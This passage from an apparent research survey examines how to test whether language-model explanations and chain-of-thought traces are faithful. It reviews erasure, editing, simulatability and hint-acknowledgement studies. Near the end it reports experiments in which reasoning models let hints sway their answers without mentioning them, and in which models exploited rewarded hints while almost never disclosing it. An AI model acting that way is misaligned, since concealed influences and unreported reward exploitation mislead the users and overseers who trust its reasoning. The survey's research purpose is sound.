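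Both parts of the erasure test were misleading. Accuracy drops to 33.8% by design, because without explanations the processor receives the same input for all three labels and can't tell them apart. Any text that identified the label would restore the difference. In a version that put all three explanations into one input, which removes this constraint, accuracy without them was still 91.2%.

A processor's score on explanations alone doesn't show how much it uses them when it also has the sentence pair. All three forms are present in every case, so the 69.4% must come largely from content, perhaps because an explanation such as "A dog is a cat" is obviously false. The processor could use content when it had only the explanations, but it mostly didn't when it also had the sentence pair. The specially trained processor had learned to compare each explanation with a sentence pair, which it couldn't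 do when the pair was removed.

The swap test is more informative, but it closely resembles the special training, so good results on it are unsurprising. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge this and add that the training could lead the system to learn other biases. For example, the processor may only check whether the explanation and the sentence pair are about the same things. An explanation about buses would fail this check for the swing pair even if the processor had learned nothing about the relation between women and mothers.

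### Changing the content but not the form

A test of dependence therefore has to change what an explanation claims and keep its form the same. Suppose that NILE labels the swing pair neutral and that the explanation for this label is "Not all women are mothers." A researcher could change it in several ways:

| Change | New explanation | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | None | Lost | Lost |
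| Use another label's explanation | "A woman is a type of person." | Different | Different |
| Use a random explanation of the same label | "Not all vehicles are buses." | Same | Different topic |
| Edit the claim | "Not all women are tall." | Same | Same topic, irrelevant reason |

If deleting the explanation or replacing it with another label's explanation changes the answer, the cause could be either form or content. The sentence about buses tests content alone, but checking its topic would be enough to reject it. The sentence about tall women is the hardest to reject, because doing so requires recognizing that a woman's height has no bearing on whether she is the child's mother.

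The same idea applies to highlights. If a predictor relies on whether the first or the last word is highlighted, replacing the highlighted word will leave its answer unchanged, but moving the highlight to the other position will reverse it.

In natural language inference, an edit that keeps the form of an explanation can usually only make the reason false or irrelevant, because the form is so closely tied to the label. Multiple-choice questions allow a stronger test, because a small edit can make the reason support a different answer. For example, "People meet their friends to have a good time" supports "have fun", while "People meet their friends to have good food" supports "tasty". *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a language model to make edits of this kind. The model changes a step-by-step explanation as little as possible so that it implies a different answer,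 and keeps the steps in place. The tested model then answers the question again with the edited text. *LExT* (2025) similarly has a larger model rewrite an explanation to imply the opposite label, and scores the tested model +1 if its answer flips and −1 if it doesn't.

If editing an explanation flips the answer, this shows that the model follows an explanation it receives. It shows that the original answer depended on the model's own explanation only if the model produced that answer in the same way. NILE's processor always receives explanations as input, so the test matches normal use. If a model answered first and explained afterwards, giving it the edited explanation lets the text influence the answer for the first time.

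Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a recent method for studying the inside of language models, have a similar two-part design. One network turns a model's activation, a list of numbers from one layer, into an English description, and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still describe the activation wrongly. The reconstruction goal doesn't require readable text either, so the developers start the training from ordinary summaries and penalize the describing network for drifting from that style.

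Anthropic's researchers also changed the content of some descriptions. When a model was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the line break included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference to steer the model. It then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, they changed a description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and the model's outputs changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the activation to the model's choice, but not that the activation must be a belief about the reward. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the edit would change the model's behavior in either case.

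## Which arrangement has produced the better explanations?

Researchers can edit an explanation to see whether the answer changes, but this tests only one system at a time. To compare arrangements, they have to build several from the same language model and judge all the explanations in the same way. Hase and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues both did this in 2020, using the base version of T5 and the human-written explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E.

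### Four arrangements and an observer

Hase and colleagues crossed two choices: what the generator receives, and whether the system is serial-task (ST) or multi-task (MT).

| | Generator receives only the input (RE) | Generator receives the input and an answer (RA) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goes to the answering model (ST) | ST-RE, as in CAGE | ST-RA, with one explanation per candidate answer, as in NILE |
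| Explanation is only a training target (MT) | MT-RE | MT-RA, as in PredictAndExplain |

The explanations were judged by simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. The observer has to predict the system's answer, even if it is wrong. This avoids a flaw in measures such as BLEU, which compare an explanation with a human one. If the correct answer is A and the system answers B, BLEU gives a higher score to an explanation worded like the human explanation for A.

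An observer can also predict correctly without a good explanation. Most people would guess "have fun" from the hamburger question alone. An explanation that reads "the answer is have fun" would give away the answer without giving a reason. Hase and colleagues designed a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to remove both effects.

Let *c*(*x*,*e*) be 1 if the observer predicts the system's answer correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let *c*(*x*) and *c*(*e*) be the same for predictions from the input alone and from the explanation alone. An explanation leaks if *c*(*e*) = 1. The score is then

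LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ [*c*(*x*,*e*) − *c*(*x*)], summed over the *n*₁ leaking cases

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ [*c*(*x*,*e*) − *c*(*x*)], summed over the *n*₀ non-leaking cases

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Subtracting *c*(*x*) removes the credit for answers that were easy to guess anyway. Averaging the two groups equally stops the leaking cases from dominating the result. Suppose that an observer sees 100 cases:

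| | Cases | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 64 | +5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 72 | +2 points |

The raw gain is 2 points, but the adjusted score is ½ (5 − 10) = −2.5. These explanations help the observer a little when they reveal the answer and mislead the observer when they don't.

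Each case scores 1, 0 or −1. In one, the question is when people buy more products, and the correct answer is "economic boom". The human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong choices. The observer predicted the answer correctly from the question alone but not after reading the explanation, so the case scores −1.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a defect. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and about 97% of those in e-SNLI leak the answer, since a good reason for an answer usually points to it. The 97% rate in e-SNLI makes the score fragile, because only about 300 of the 9,824 test pairs have non-leaking explanations, and those pairs determine half of the score.

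The observer was another copy of T5, trained to predict each system's answers. During training, the researchers randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so the observer learned to predict from either one alone. Without this step, it relied too much on the explanations, which made its predictions from the input alone worse than they should have been.

### What the arrangements scored

The e-SNLI systems in the table learned from 10% of the training data, and the CoS-E systems learned from version 1.0 of the dataset, which has three choices per question. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Observer accuracy is the unadjusted percentage of answers that the observer predicts from the input and the explanation together.

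| | LAS: e-SNLI | LAS: CoS-E | Observer accuracy: e-SNLI | Observer accuracy: CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36 | 90.11 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72 | 81.05 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97 | 92.31 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87 | 82.21 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84 | 88.53 |

The adjustment makes a large difference. MT-RA has the highest observer accuracy on both datasets, above even the human explanations, but on CoS-E its adjusted score is slightly negative. BLEU scores hardly differ between the systems, and on e-SNLI all four score between 19 and 21.

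Generators that received an answer did better than those that didn't, whichever way the system used the explanation. MT-RE did worst because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer, which is unsurprising because it writes its answer and its explanation separately from the same input. ST-RE's problem was that its explanations tended to leak the answer when the observer could already guess it.

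The experiment favors explanations written for a particular answer, but leaves open whether they should come before or after the decision. Although ST-RA is called "rationalizing", it writes explanations for candidate answers before making its final choice. Only MT-RA explains an answer that the system has already given, and it scored about 12 points below ST-RA on CoS-E.

The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test cases but not the random variation between training runs, which had a larger effect. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, MT-RE's score on e-SNLI rose from −15.83 in the original run to −5.55 and −4.66 in the new ones. MT-RA's score on CoS-E ranged from −1.31 to 6.33. Receiving an answer was still an advantage in every run on both datasets. The claim that ST-RA matches human explanations holds for e-SNLI, but on CoS-E the human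 explanations scored higher in all three runs.

The results were less clear when a different language model, RoBERTa, was the observer on e-SNLI. Human explanations scored −1.09 and ST-RA scored 4.74, and both intervals included zero.

None of the four arrangements changed task accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Compared with a T5 model that gives no explanations, the largest drops were 0.47 points on e-SNLI and 2.10 points on CoS-E.

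Hase and colleagues also tried to improve the score directly by training a multi-task system together with an observer. They rewarded explanations that helped the observer when it also had the input and penalized those that revealed the answer on their own. For MT-RA on CoS-E, the more stable of their two methods cut leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08. But of this method's four changes in LAS, only MT-RE's improvement on e-SNLI, from −15.83 to −10.08, was statistically significant.

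### Do people agree with the observer?

T5 stands in for a human reader here, so three of the researchers checked it by playing the observer themselves. For each of 600 cases, one predicted the answer from the input, another from the explanation and the third from both. They agreed with T5 about leakage in 78% of cases. T5 had classed 214 explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could tell the answer from 87 of them, which accounts for most of the disagreements. That error rate is worrying because the non-leaking group counts for half of the score, even though it is usually the smaller group.

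Agreement on the scores of individual cases was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29 (1 would be perfect). In 159 cases, T5 could predict the answer only with the explanation's help. The researchers found the explanation equally useful in only 50 of these. In most of the others, they could already predict the answer from the input.

Crowd workers then rated explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they told the reader why someone had picked an answer. Each saw five explanations of the same case, one from a person and one from each system. The ratings did not follow LAS. What predicted them best was whether the explanation gave the answer away:

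| | Mean rating, non-leaking | Mean rating, leaking |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 2.44 | 2.58 |
| e-SNLI | 3.02 | 3.21 |

These differences are small but statistically significant, and they appeared even though workers had instructions to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Such ratings may therefore partly measure how clearly a text points to an answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that models may likewise learn to attend to leakage in human explanations and miss their other content.

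### A joint model against a pipeline

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two arrangements. In their pipeline, one model writes an explanation from the input, and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Their joint model writes the label and then the explanation. Like Kumar and Talukdar, they argue that a model that isn't given the label must infer it before writing an explanation. They doubt that a model can do this well if it has never learned from labels.

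To check, they trained a classifier to find the correct answer from human explanations without seeing the input, except for the answer choices in CoS-E. They then gave it each system's explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz later repeated the comparison and added a system with a separate explainer that receives the predicted answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that a classifier recovered from explanations alone.

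| Source of the explanations | Study | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Pipeline | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Joint model | Wiegreffe and colleagues | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| People | Jang and Lukasiewicz | 97.90 | 86.63 | 69.12 |
| Explanation first | Jang and Lukasiewicz | 88.27 | 51.61 | 36.15 |
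| Joint model | Jang and Lukasiewicz | 89.74 | 60.91 | 52.01 |
| Answer first, separate explainer | Jang and Lukasiewicz | 89.94 | 61.54 | 57.99 |

In both studies, generators without access to an answer did worst. The gap is small on e-SNLI, perhaps because its half a million training pairs share three labels, so a generator can learn what an explanation of each label looks like. CoS-E has fewer than 10,000 training questions, and nearly every question has its own choices.

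These figures are scored against the *correct* answer, however, so a system that explains a wrong answer well gets no credit. The answer-first system's own answers were right 90.81%, 65.05% and 57.74% of the time, close to the rates at which the classifier recovered the correct answer from its explanations. Much of its advantage may come from answering more questions correctly.

The same problem affects the quality score that Wiegreffe and colleagues use in the rest of their study. They take a model that answers from the input and the explanation, and subtract the accuracy of a model that answers from the input alone:

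quality = accuracy(*x*,*e*) − accuracy(*x*)

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 7.77 | 21.26 | 19.09 |
| Pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |

The generated explanations all made the answering model less accurate. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, a 2022 paper, found the same for generators that receive only the input. Explanations from generators trained on CoS-E scored −13.1, and those from generators trained on ECQA, a newer set of explanations for the same questions, scored −12.36.

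Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a negative score can mean either that the explanations are poor or that they faithfully support wrong answers. They still used correct answers because they wanted to measure explanations of deliberately damaged inputs, for which the system's own answer is often unusable as a label.

Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint model was also less accurate than a T5 model that only answers, by 4.32 points on CoS-E 1.0 and 6.14 on version 1.11. Hase and colleagues had found no such loss, possibly because they had T5 score the given choices and took the most likely one, while Wiegreffe and colleagues let it write any words as its answer.

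### How much is missing without the input?

A pipeline that hides the input can work only if the explanation contains enough information to produce the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this with explanations written by people, so that any missing information could not be due to a model's poor writing. They trained one model to answer from the explanation alone and another to answer from both the explanation and the input.

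| | Explanation alone | Explanation and input | Accuracy lost without the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 1.05 points |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84% | 90.42% | 5.58 points |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63% | 80.84% | 12.21 points |

The loss is probably small for e-SNLI because its explanations had to be self-contained, unlike those in CoS-E. Part of the loss on CoS-E version 1.11 must also come from its faulty annotations.

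Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that such pipelines are a poor fit for tasks that need reasoning. Their result counts against the strict version, in which the second model never receives the input. Giving that model the input too would restore the missing information, but the model could then ignore the explanation, as NILE's processor largely did before its special training.

### Two tests of association

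The joint model is the obvious alternative if pipelines are unsuitable, but its design does not tie the explanation to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for signs that related processes inside the model produce both.

Their test of *robustness equivalence* asks whether labels and explanations break down under the same amount of noise:

1. T5 turns each token of the input into a vector. The researchers add random numbers to every vector, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².
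2. The joint model writes a label and an explanation from the noisy input.
3. The researchers count how many labels have changed and compute the quality score of the explanations.
4. They repeat this with more noise, up to σ² = 35.

On the hamburger question, the model's answer and explanation got worse together as σ² increased. If the labels had changed while the explanations stayed good, or the reverse, the two could not be closely associated. At σ² = 10, the model still answered "have fun" and explained that eating a hamburger with friends is fun. At 20, it gave no valid answer and wrote "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30, it just repeated "indigestion".

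On CoS-E 1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the explanation quality score was lowest at 20. Beyond that, the score rose, probably because the explanations had become such gibberish that the answering model ignored them. The researchers drew similar conclusions from the other two datasets.

This is fairly weak evidence that the label and the explanation are connected. Both come from one network reading the same noisy input, so enough noise would probably ruin both even if they relied on different information. At high noise levels, the model also stopped writing the marker that separates the two, and the researchers then counted the label as wrong.

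*Feature importance agreement* is more specific. It asks whether the words that matter for the label also matter for the explanation. The researchers measured importance with gradients, which show how much a tiny change in a token's vector would change the model's output:

*a*(*x*ᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∇ₓᵢ *l*ₖ‖₁

Here *l*ₖ is the model's score for the *k*-th output token, and the expression inside the bars is the gradient of that score with respect to the vector of input token *i*. The bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. An input token's importance for the label is the total of these sums over the label's tokens, and its importance for the explanation is the total over the explanation's tokens.

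The test then has three steps:

1. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in each input that matter most for the label, retrain the model on the masked data, and measure the quality of its explanations.
2. Do the same with the tokens that matter most for the explanation, and measure the accuracy of its labels.
3. Compare both results with those of models retrained after masking random tokens.

Retraining adapts the model to gaps in the text, so a drop in performance reflects the missing words and not just the strange format. Wiegreffe and colleagues first confirmed that masking the tokens important for one output damaged that output more than random masking did. They then found that masking the tokens important for the explanation hurt label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens important for the label. The same pattern held in the other direction, and on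 all three datasets.

### Why passing is not enough

If the words that led a model to its label had no effect on its explanation, the explanation could hardly be a report of how the model used them. For this reason, Wiegreffe and colleagues call association between the label and the explanation necessary for a faithful explanation, but not sufficient.

For example, suppose a joint model labels the swing pair neutral only because "mother" is common in neutral hypotheses, and then explains that a woman need not be a mother. "Mother" matters for both outputs, and noise that hides it would damage both. The model could therefore pass both tests even though it used the word as a statistical cue for the label and as part of an argument in the explanation. Gradients show which words matter, but not how the model uses them. Random masking is also an easy baseline to beat, since "hamburger" and "friends"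 would matter for almost any task involving that question.

The tests also can't show that the answer depended on the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect how the model decides, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the generated reasoning. An explanation written after the label can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

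Training a joint model on good reasons also doesn't reliably teach it to use them. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), Ross, Peters and Marasović trained six models of 140 to 774 million parameters to write an answer followed by an explanation, then tested the models on cases where shortcuts fail, such as sentence pairs in which "nobody" or "sleeping" does not go with its usual label. Learning to explain tended to make models less dependent on shortcuts when training data were scarce, but often more dependent when data were plentiful. The effect also varied with model type and task.

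### How far the results carry

The two studies agree that a generator writes worse explanations when it has no answer to explain, and Jang and Lukasiewicz support this. But the three studies are less independent than they look, because they all used the same small model and the same two English datasets.

They also measured different things. *REV* (2022) compares the two main scores. LAS measures whether an explanation helps predict the system's own answer and adjusts for leakage, while Wiegreffe and colleagues' score measures whether it helps predict the correct answer and makes no such adjustment. LAS comes closer to measuring whether an explanation describes the model, but a separate explainer could still score well on it by writing informative defenses of whatever answer it receives.

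Later researchers have questioned the scores. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) and *RORA* (2024) warn that averaging the two groups may not be enough to correct for leakage when most explanations leak. *RORA* proposes a score designed to withstand leakage.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) replaced the explanation with the system's own answer. No text could make that answer easier to predict, so they reasoned that a sound score should be about equally high whether the answer was right or wrong. On e-SNLI, a score similar to that of Hase and colleagues, but without the leakage adjustment, differed by 33 points between the two cases. The observer had already learned enough about language to predict correct answers from the input, so the explanation could add little. With an observer trained from scratch, the difference was under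 2 points.

A comparison between two systems can therefore partly reflect how often each one is right. Chan and colleagues also see a limit that a better observer would not remove. The answer alone gets the highest possible score in their test, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it.

Stronger observers have made the problem of prior knowledge worse. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had current language models predict the labels that text classifiers would assign. The classifier was wrong on half of each test set, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Given only the task description and the class names, observers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any explanation. Adding explanations produced small gains for three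 of the four observers, most clearly where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

When the researchers hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", the explanations that scored best just named the hidden class. This is another case of leakage, even though the test was meant to force observers to use the explanations.

With large language models, the closest counterpart to the old comparison is between reasons written before the answer and reasons written after it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave judges a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and had them predict its answer to a variant, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats as a test of faithfulness. The order made almost no difference. Reasons written before the answer (chain of thought) improved a weaker judge's accuracy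 by 30.2 points and a stronger judge's by 14.9, compared with 31.5 and 15.6 for explanations written after it.

Hong and Roth's next study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), found a large difference. It used questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge had to predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exact matches by about 3 to 4 points, and chain of thought raised it by 18 to 24.

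But in one of Hong and Roth's printed examples, the chain of thought includes the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, which is what the judge needs to know for the other question. They also gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models, so most of the reasoning's value to the judge came from information about the passage, not about Llama.

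## Where do chain-of-thought and prompted explanations fit?

The systems of 2018 to 2021 learned to explain from human-written examples. A large language model doesn't need this training, because a user can ask it for reasons. The request determines whether the reasons come before or after the answer, so one model can work in several of the older arrangements.

Chain of thought began as a way to get better answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could get a model to write out steps without worked solutions. Adding that sentence raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems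 from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write long reasoning by default. This training mostly rewards correct final answers, so the text before the answer, called the trace, only has to help the model reach the correct answer, not explain it well to a reader.

### One question in three forms

Suppose a user gives a model the hamburger question, with its choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and asks it to think step by step. The model might write that people usually meet friends for company, that the question is about what they are trying to do, and that "have fun" therefore fits best. This chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model still has the question in its context when it answers, so this is the looser version of explain-then-predict. CAGE needed two models for this, while here a single model writes both the chain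 of thought and the answer.

If the user asks only for the answer, the model returns "have fun". If the user then asks why, the model writes that a shared meal is a social occasion. This is predict-then-explain with the same weights in both steps. The answer can't depend on the explanation, because it was complete before the explanation began.

A reasoning model can produce both kinds of text for one question. It writes a trace (*e*₁), then an answer (*y*), then an account for the user (*e*₂), with joint probability *p*(*e*₁|*x*) · *p*(*y*|*x*,*e*₁) · *p*(*e*₂|*x*,*e*₁,*y*). In the trace, the model might reject "tasty" because it describes food, not an aim, and "indigestion" because nobody tries to get it, which leaves "have fun". In the account, it might then explain that friends eat together to enjoy each other's company. Both texts support the same answer, but the trace does so by elimination,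 while the account gives a reason that does not appear in the trace.

| | Text for the hamburger question | Position | Could the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | People meet friends for company, so "have fun" fits best. | Before the answer | Yes |
| Prompted explanation | A shared meal is a social occasion. | After the answer | No |
| Reasoning model's trace | "Tasty" is not an aim and nobody wants indigestion, which leaves "have fun". | Before the answer | Yes |
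| Reasoning model's account for the user | Friends eat together to enjoy each other's company. | After the answer | No |

Explanation and answer can appear in a different order within a trace than in the text as a whole. A trace that discusses each choice in turn resembles the output of the systems that write one explanation per candidate answer. In another trace, the first sentence might choose "have fun" and the next ten justify it. Those ten sentences come before the official answer but after the decision.

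Users often can't tell which arrangement they are looking at, because they may never see the trace. Without it, a reasoning model's reply looks the same as a plain answer with an explanation added afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what several companies offered to developers in May 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models returned summaries of their reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's could return the full trace, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and some omitted the trace by default.

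A summary of a reasoning trace is a separate text to classify. It describes the trace, so it can omit or misstate a step even if the trace accurately records how the model reached its answer. Tests of the trace therefore don't automatically apply to the summary that a user reads.

### How recent schemes classify them

Calderon and Reichart classify chain of thought as predict-and-explain. Their explain-then-predict class covers only systems whose predictor works from the explanation alone, such as Lei and colleagues' system for beer reviews. A model that writes a chain of thought still has the question in its input when it answers, so it counts as predict-and-explain. That class also includes systems that answer first and explain afterwards, whose explanations can't affect the answer as a chain of thought can.

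Calderon and Reichart's distinction matters because a model that still has the question can answer without using its own reasoning. This risk is a reason to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't make a chain of thought equivalent to an explanation written after the answer.

Sun treats chain of thought as a separate form, partly because researchers introduced it to improve performance and partly because it usually has more structure than other free-text explanations. The thesis gives it the same formula as explain-then-predict, apart from the subscripts, but compares it to self-rationalization. These are compatible because the formula describes the order of the texts, while the comparison is about how many models write them. The subscripts show that the explainer and predictor have separate parameters in explain-then-predict and shared ones in chain of thought.

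Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, leave chain of thought out. They define a natural language explanation as a text that conveys how parts of the input influenced a prediction, along with context for a particular user or task. This excludes raw reasoning traces, which are not written for a user. They also limit their taxonomy to explanations that are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, meaning that they don't rely on the model's architecture or parameters. Within those limits, the taxonomy has three parts:

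- **Context** covers the task, the type of data, the audience and the goal. The goal can be to help people understand the model, to inform them about the task, or to let them detect the model's errors.
- **Generation and presentation** covers which model writes the explanation, what it receives, whether the user can ask follow-up questions, and what form the result takes.
- **Evaluation** covers 15 desirable properties and three settings for testing them, which are automated tests, studies with laypeople, and use in a real application.

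One example is a system that looks for unusual events in drone images, such as a person standing in the middle of a road. The operator needs to know how the event differs from normal patterns, and the developer needs to know how the model detected it. A field agent needs a description of the situation and a recommended response, while an auditor checks whether the decision followed the rules and was reached in a valid way.

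These categories are useful for designing an explanation, but they don't indicate whether the answer depended on the explanation, or even whether the same model produced both. The first of the 15 properties, correctness, does require an explanation to accurately reflect the system's reasoning. Nejadgholi and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary for every audience, but they don't address how to guarantee it in their study.

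| | Chain of thought | Explanation prompted after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon and Reichart | Predict-and-explain; intrinsic and model-specific | Predict-and-explain; intrinsic and model-specific |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues | Outside the definition | Post-hoc and model-agnostic |
| Sun | A form of its own, with the formula of explain-then-predict | A natural language explanation, with the formula of predict-then-explain |

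The sharpest disagreement is over explanations that follow an answer, which Calderon and Reichart call intrinsic and Nejadgholi and colleagues call post-hoc. They also disagree about whether these explanations are model-specific. The term "model-agnostic" is accurate in that a user can ask for one without access to the model's parameters, but it is misleading because those parameters produce the text.

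In a third case, noted by Zhao and colleagues, a large language model can write a post-hoc explanation for another machine-learning model's prediction. This explanation fits the taxonomy of Nejadgholi and colleagues but not Calderon and Reichart's definition, though its wording might be identical to what the predicting model would have written about itself.

### Early tests of the chain of thought

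A chain of thought can fail as an explanation in two ways. The answer may not depend on it, or the answer may depend on it while something the text doesn't mention shaped both. Researchers tested for these failures separately in 2023.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for influences on a model's answer that its explanation left out. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a cue that pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt began with solved examples in which the correct choice was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported the answer favored by the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

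One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without the cue, the model wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer, and correctly answered "plausible". When the earlier answers had all been (A), and (A) was "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably refers to a yard line in American football or golf, and answered "implausible".

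This shows that the explanation was incomplete, but the answer may still have depended on it. The row of (A)s may have led the model to write the false claim about American football, which may then have led it to the answer. In that case, the chain of thought would have helped produce the answer, much like the highlight "disappointed", which a selector chose because of "Iran".

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested dependence by changing the reasoning itself. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and made four kinds of change:

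- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of similar length.
- They reworded it without changing its meaning.

To multiply 47 × 86, a correct chain of thought might compute 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. A researcher could change 282 to 292. If the model then answers 4,052, its answer followed the written step. If it still answers 4,042, it may have computed the product some other way, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

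Compared with answering directly, using a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain of thought did not come merely from the extra tokens before the answer. Rewording the chain of thought didn't remove the benefit, which suggests that the model was not relying on a code hidden in the exact phrasing.

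An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one. A model may reach "have fun" both directly and through its reasoning. Deleting the reasoning would then leave the answer unchanged even if the model had used it.

Editing the text also leaves the model's knowledge in place. If a researcher deletes the sentence about meeting friends for company, the model still has that fact in its parameters. Sun describes an alternative by Tutek and colleagues, who make a model unlearn the content of a reasoning step and check whether its answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the knowledge a step expresses, not whether it depends on the written step. Later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text could also shift the scores substantially, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model.

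### Reasoning models and unmentioned hints

Reasoning models are trained to solve problems through long written reasoning, so they might have been expected to do better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the cue test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favored a certain answer and an answer key in the question's metadata. Each model answered every question with and without the hint. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether it acknowledged using the hint in its reasoning trace.

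When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's did so 39% of the time. These rates were higher than those of comparable models without reasoning training, but most traces still left out the hint. Brevity doesn't explain the omissions well, because Claude's traces that left out the hint were longer on average (2,064 tokens) than those that acknowledged it (1,439 tokens).

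Chen and colleagues also tested whether more training of the usual kind, which rewards correct answers on hard problems, would make models acknowledge hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, yet in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

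Sun cites an objection from Zaman and Srivastava (2026), who argue that a trace may omit an influential cue because the model has limited space to write, and that such a trace is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. The token counts above are some evidence against the limited-space explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although a long trace can still run out of room. The more important part of the objection is the distinction between incomplete and false accounts, since every explanation leaves things out. But a trace that gives only the facts of the question as reasons misleads a user who wants to know whether a professor's opinion swayed the model.

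In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw the strongest conclusion, arguing that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpreting a model. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent chain-of-thought papers they examined treated it as a way to interpret models. A transformer handles many pieces of information in parallel, and a written sequence of steps can give only a simplified account of that computation. In one of their examples, a model writes that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is 16, although the correct length is 13. It later uses 13 to compute the perimeter and gets the right total, so some part of the computation corrected the error, but the text never mentions the correction.

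They think researchers can keep using chain of thought, but should treat it as one source of evidence and check it with methods that test what caused the answer.

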